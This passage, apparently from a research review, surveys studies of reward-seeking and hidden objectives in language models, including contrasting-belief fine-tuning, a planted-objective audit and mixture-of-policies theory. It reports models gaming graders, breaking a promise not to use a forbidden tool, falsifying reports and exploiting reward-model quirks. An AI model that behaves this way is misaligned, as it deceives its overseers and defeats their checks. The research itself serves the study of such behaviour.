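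The main advantage of forecasting is that it is faster than fine-tuning. Forecasts for Qwen3 14B took about 450 seconds on one processor, compared with 1,700 to 2,500 seconds for fine-tuning. Someone could test many questions this way before training, but they would still have to think of the relevant ones, such as questions about pandas.

### The same data at different checkpoints

The effect of a dataset can also depend on exactly when pretraining stopped. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) took checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in its pretraining, and fine-tuned them on the same insecure code. They then measured how the probability of choosing misaligned answers changed. Some checkpoints became more misaligned and others slightly safer, and the direction switched repeatedly as pretraining went on.

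A forecast based only on the dataset must be wrong for some of these checkpoints. Methods that use the original model's activations might do better, since those activations differ between checkpoints, but a forecast for one checkpoint might not hold for another. The line between domains could have the same problem if its constants change between checkpoints.

Scores on ordinary benchmarks stayed stable throughout pretraining, so they would give little warning. Wen and colleagues found similar swings on simple prompts where following a superficial pattern gives the wrong answer. In one type of prompt, the answers to a series of sums are 1, 2, 3 and so on, but the answer to the next sum breaks the sequence. OLMo 3 32B got 81% of these right after training on 2.17 trillion words and word fragments, none after 2.19 trillion, and 82% after 2.21 trillion.

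Wen and colleagues used such prompts to choose one checkpoint that usually resisted superficial patterns and one that usually followed them. They gave both the same further training, which included some safety examples, and then tested them with attacks that supply the beginning of a harmful answer. The checkpoint that had resisted the patterns scored 53% for robustness, and the other scored 21%. The more robust checkpoint also did better than the final pretraining checkpoint. The prompts were therefore useful for predicting robustness before any fine-tuning, but Wen and colleagues had deliberately chosen two extreme checkpoints, and differences between more typical ones may be harder to predict.

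## Language models that pursue what the grader wants

After pretraining, developers usually train a language model further by reinforcement learning, in which an automated *grader* scores each answer. For a programming task, the grader might run tests on the code. For an open question, it might be a second model. A model can earn a high score by doing the task as intended, or by working out what the grader checks for and supplying that. In the second case, the cue is what the grader appears to reward.

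*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls a model *reward-seeking* to the degree that it represents its grader and bases its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. The paper gives an example from a version of OpenAI's o3 that had no safety training. The prompt asked for a random odd number but also contained apparently stray metadata about a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4.

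### Why approval and the intended goal coincide

As long as the grader rewards the right answers, a model that pursues the grader's approval behaves just like one that pursues the intended goal. In CoinRun, an agent that sought the coin and one that sought the end of the level also behaved alike when the coin was always at the end, but the designers could vary the coin's position and the reward would stay with the coin. A language model's reward is the grader's verdict. If developers add tasks on which the grader is wrong, the model that pursues approval scores higher, so training favours it. If they correct the grader, the two models behave alike on those tasks too.

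Searching for high-regret tasks, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues did in their grid worlds, would not help either, because a model that anticipates the grader perfectly has no regret on any task.

Højmark and colleagues expect the two kinds of model to behave differently when a grader is absent, mistaken or no longer able to affect the model. Ordinary alignment tests may miss this difference because they also have a grader.

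### Two copies with opposite beliefs

The obvious experiment is to state the grader's preference in the prompt, but a capable model may recognise this as a test. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) includes a transcript in which GPT-5.5 recognised the test and wrote code in the style the user preferred.

The researchers therefore changed what models believed by *synthetic document fine-tuning*, which trains a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and textbook passages that treat some claim as true. The documents described what the grader or another party prefers, but not how AI models behave, since a model might simply imitate the behavior described.

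The first experiments used three choices of programming style with no right answer, such as whether to build a list with a loop or with a one-line "comprehension". Teaching a model a single belief gave ambiguous results, because a model that starts writing comprehensions after learning that the grader likes them may be seeking reward, or may have inferred that users like them too. In a preliminary test, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned from the documents that European law favoured comprehensions. It concluded that the leadership must endorse the law, and started using comprehensions.

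To remove this ambiguity, Højmark and colleagues made two copies of each model. One learned that the grader prefers style *f* and another party prefers the opposite, and the other copy learned the reverse. The measure is

grader gap = (rate of *f* when the grader prefers *f*) − (rate of *f* when the other party prefers *f*)

If the first copy writes comprehensions 70% of the time and the second 40%, the gap is 30 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that sides with the other party has a negative gap. Before averaging over many tasks, they converted each rate *p* to log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), because a rate near 100% has little room to rise. On that scale, a rise from 90% to 99% counts as 2.40 and a rise from 46% to 55% as 0.36.

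Højmark and colleagues checked the measure on three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, which they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming problems, every gap favoured the party that the model had learned to please. But on three other sets of tasks, the user-pleasing version's gap slightly favoured the grader over users. They attribute this to the version's weak training and to the original model, which already favoured the grader, although training had moved the gap towards users. Comparing gaps between versions of a model is probably safer than inferring much from the size of a single gap.

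A more independent check used two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to exploit flaws in their graders. On comprehensions, this training raised the average grader gap from 33 to 86 points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 points for Kimi K2.5. Redwood also thought that the Kimi model had learned this behaviour less thoroughly.

### Early and late versions of o3

Højmark and colleagues then tested four versions of o3, saved at different stages of one reinforcement-learning run that focused on capabilities. They formed every possible pair from the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. With six pairs, three styles and two directions, they needed 36 fine-tuned copies of each version.

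Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gaps in favour of the grader grew over the run, while the gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little, so later versions had not just become more responsive to authority in general. The increase was clear on short programming problems, but results were mixed on some longer tasks.

From these results about style, the researchers predicted that the late version's honesty would also depend more on what it believed about the grader. In the main test, a model has to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but it needs the tool to finish its programming task. One copy had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while the leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise:

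| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The prediction was right, and a test in which models could falsify regulatory reports gave the same pattern. Predicting honesty from programming style is a real forecast, because they are different kinds of behaviour. However, the forecast was only about which of two versions would have the larger gap, so a guess would have been right half the time.

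The late version broke its promise about as often before the fine-tuning as after learning that the grader rewards finishing. The gap is large because the other copy, which learned that the grader rewards honesty, mostly kept its promises. The experiment therefore shows that the model's honesty depended on what it had learned about the grader, but not that a belief about the grader made an honest model dishonest.

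This is good evidence on the second of the four questions, how much a particular model relies on a cue. It also bears on the fourth, because researchers had named and described the proxy goal of reward-seeking years earlier, and the late version pursued it competently, making the promise and then using the tool anyway.

Simpler evidence would have been less informative. A model with either goal could score highly in training. Counting transcripts that mention graders would hardly have distinguished two versions of o3, which both reasoned about graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts on tests designed to elicit reward-seeking. Earlier work had found that this reasoning became more common over the training run. A model can also act on a belief about its grader without writing it down.

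The trend may not hold for other models. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, the blogger vigji (2026) tried to replicate it with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no such effect. This is evidence that reinforcement learning on checkable tasks does not always make a model noticeably more reward-seeking, but it does not refute the finding about o3, since the two models and their training differ in many ways.

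### A contrast set for goals

The two copies work much like a contrast set. They get the same task but hold opposite beliefs about what the grader wants, and the researchers check whether their behaviour differs accordingly. The other party is given the opposite preference to the grader's, so a model can't satisfy both, which makes each task a distinguishing case.

But this changes two beliefs at once, so the gap measures how much the model favors one party over the other. The gap could be zero if the model cares equally about the grader and the users, or if it cares about neither. It could also be small if the model has learned the beliefs but does not recall them during the task. Højmark and colleagues found low recall in some settings, so a small gap is weak evidence that a model does not seek reward.

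A contrast set also changes the model's input, whereas this experiment changes the model itself. Each copy was trained on about 9,200 documents, or 20 million words and word fragments, which may have changed more than the intended beliefs. The early version of o3 broke its promise much less often after training on either set of documents than before. Højmark and colleagues suspect that both sets made honesty and promise-keeping more prominent. They had also left out the ordinary text that usually accompanies such documents in training, to make the new beliefs more prominent.

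Comparing two copies cancels out any change that affects both equally, but not a difference in how well the early and late versions absorb the documents. The late version might learn them more thoroughly, or reason for longer and so have more chances to recall them. Højmark and colleagues examined several such explanations and found none that adequately accounted for the trend. The smaller changes in the gaps between the other parties are also evidence against these explanations, because better recall should have affected those gaps too.

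### An audit of a planted objective

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) had already used synthetic documents to give a model a reward-seeking objective in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. The documents described 52 supposed quirks of reward models, the models that score answers in training. One was giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, even where it does not belong. The researchers then trained the model to exploit 47 of the quirks and left out the other five.

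The model also exploited the quirks left out of training, which it would not have done if it had learned only 47 separate habits. The better explanation is that it had learned a general rule, to do whatever it believed reward models rate highly, and applied it to new cases using what it had learned from the documents. Anyone who suspected this rule could have predicted the specific behaviours by reading the documents. Because the researchers had planted both the knowledge and the habit, the result shows that such a goal can generalise, but not how often ordinary training produces one.

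They also ran an audit in which four teams tried to find the model's objective without knowing how it had been trained. Three teams had access to the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. They used sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and prompts designed to make the model reveal its objective. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and read its answers, and it did not find the objective.

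Only one team was in that position, so the comparison can't establish that an audit needs access to a model's internals or training data. Searching the data was also easier than usual because the quirks were spelled out in some of the training documents. If a model became reward-seeking through ordinary training, there might be no such documents. Still, the audit is a better test of whether people can discover an unknown cue than the experiments in which researchers already knew what to look for. The auditors also had to identify a goal.

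### Identical questions, opposite results

A model may also act on cues about which set of tasks an input belongs to. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) built a model in which such a cue determines whether training helps or harms. They used Gemma 3 1B, a small language model, and easy multiple-choice science questions. Each question appeared under the label "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B", with nothing else changed.

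They first fine-tuned the model on 1,500 examples of two characters. Alice answers correctly under label A and refuses under label B, while Bob does the opposite. Each answer begins with the character's name. After this stage, the model answered as each character about half the time, whichever label it saw.

They then used reinforcement learning on 480 questions with label A, rewarding only correct answers. The name earned nothing in itself, but the model soon answered almost always as Alice. These are the average accuracies over five runs:

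| Label on the question | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.00 |

The original Gemma model had scored 0.65 on these questions. Training under label A therefore restored most of its ability, but left it with no correct answers to the same questions under label B. Training under label B had the reverse effect.

The figure of 0.63 looks low if Alice's share had doubled from one half. Barzdukas and colleagues found that their scoring method caused this, because it always took the model's most likely answer, which exaggerates small imbalances between the characters. In a preliminary run that sampled answers at random, accuracy under label A doubled from 0.30 to 0.60.

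The mathematics behind the experiment treats the model as a mixture of fixed policies, where a policy is a rule for responding to prompts. Policy *i* has a weight *w*ᵢ, its share of the answers, and earns an average reward *r*ᵢ on the training tasks. Each weight depends on an adjustable score ηᵢ, with *w*ᵢ proportional to e^(ηᵢ). If training follows the slope of the average reward *r̄*, the scores change at the rate

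dηᵢ/d*t* = *w*ᵢ(*r*ᵢ − *r̄*)

A policy's weight grows when it earns more than the average reward and shrinks when it earns less. Over time, all the weight goes to the policies with the highest training reward. Their behavior on other tasks does not affect their weight, so nothing in training preserves correct answers under label B.

Before reinforcement learning began, the researchers could start the model's answer with "I am Alice" and see that Alice answered under label A and refused under label B. Since only Alice earned a reward under label A, training there could be expected to produce refusals under label B. The more obvious forecast, that practice on a question helps with the same question under another label, would have been badly wrong.

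The researchers had built the two characters, so they knew which label to check. They present the model as an existence proof that success in training does not guarantee the same behaviour elsewhere, and do not expect natural failures to look much like it. It is a limited example of a wrong goal, because refusing to answer takes no skill. But the refusals are not an ordinary capability failure, since the model could still answer the same questions under the other label.

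### What feedback cannot settle

Even perfect feedback cannot guarantee honesty. Friedl and colleagues illustrate this with a system that answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind. The reports don't record sunshine. If someone asks whether the sun was shining, the developers can score the answer only by what they can observe, so the score cannot depend directly on the sunshine.

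An honest system would give its own best estimate. Another system might predict which answer the developers would judge true and give that one. If the developers' evaluations are always correct in training, both systems earn full marks. Their answers differ later if the developers make a mistake that the system can detect. For example, if a wind gauge jammed at "no wind" without the developers knowing, the honest system would report its own estimate of the wind, while the other would answer "no wind".

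The proof applies to any training strategy that does not favor one *robustly capable* system over another. A robustly capable system does as well as possible on the training objective under every shift in its environment.

The theorem does not establish how likely the dishonest outcome is. It also does not rule out strategies for choosing between equally capable systems by other criteria, such as how they work internally.

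The equation for mixtures suggests that a policy's starting weight might decide between goals that earn the same reward. Suppose two policies both earn the highest possible reward, but one starts with a larger weight. Its score grows faster, because the rate of growth is proportional to *w*ᵢ. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that its lead keeps increasing as training removes the worse policies. In this idealised setting, training amplifies the model's initial preference, so a forecaster would want to measure that preference before training. Real training also changes the policies, so the starting weights are a less certain guide.

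### Varied training and general strategies

When a model relies on a narrow cue, developers often make its training tasks more varied. But *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. The prediction comes from the paper's mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

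A simplified example shows why training on many kinds of task could lead a model to pursue what the grader wants. Suppose training rewards the model 10,000 times, divided evenly among the kinds of task, and a separate habit would work for each kind. With one kind of task, the habit and the general strategy of pleasing the grader can each be rewarded up to 10,000 times, so whichever was more common at the start is likely to stay ahead. With 100 kinds, each habit can be rewarded only 100 times, but the general strategy can still be rewarded 10,000 times, so it could overtake the habits even if it was rare at first.

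The forum post *Physics of RL* reaches a similar hypothesis with a separate toy model. The rarer reward-seeking reasoning is before training, the more varied the training has to be for that reasoning to become dominant. Each tenfold drop in its starting probability multiplies the variety needed by about the same factor.

A trait can also spread without anyone rewarding it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes this with the Price equation, which biologists use to calculate how selection changes the average level of a trait. For a fixed set of possible answers, it reduces to

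change in the average of *s* = Cov(*w*, *s*)

Here *s* is how strongly an answer shows the trait, *w* is the factor by which training multiplies the answer's probability, and Cov is their covariance, which is positive if they tend to rise together. Suppose 30% of a model's answers involve reasoning about the grader, and training makes those answers 1.4 times as likely on average. The share rises to 42%, and the covariance is 0.12.

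The study's simplest experiment had 512 prompts with 16 possible actions each. The reward depended on a hidden measure of each action's quality, not on the action's traits. Traits that correlated positively with the reward still became more common, and negatively correlated traits became rarer. By the same logic, reasoning about the grader should spread if it tends to accompany high-scoring answers, even if developers didn't intend it.

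Placing the coin randomly in a few levels taught CoinRun agents to stop ignoring it, and more varied tasks may likewise remove many narrow cues from a language model's training. But every new task with a grader also gives the model another opportunity to learn that pleasing graders earns reward. A forecaster who searched the tasks for giveaway words or labels could find fewer of them and wrongly conclude that the model was less likely to have learned a proxy.

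The results for o3 are consistent with the prediction but do not test it, because they come from different stages of one run, not from runs with more and less varied tasks. A direct test would train copies of one model on different numbers of task types, with the same amount of compute, and compare their grader gaps.
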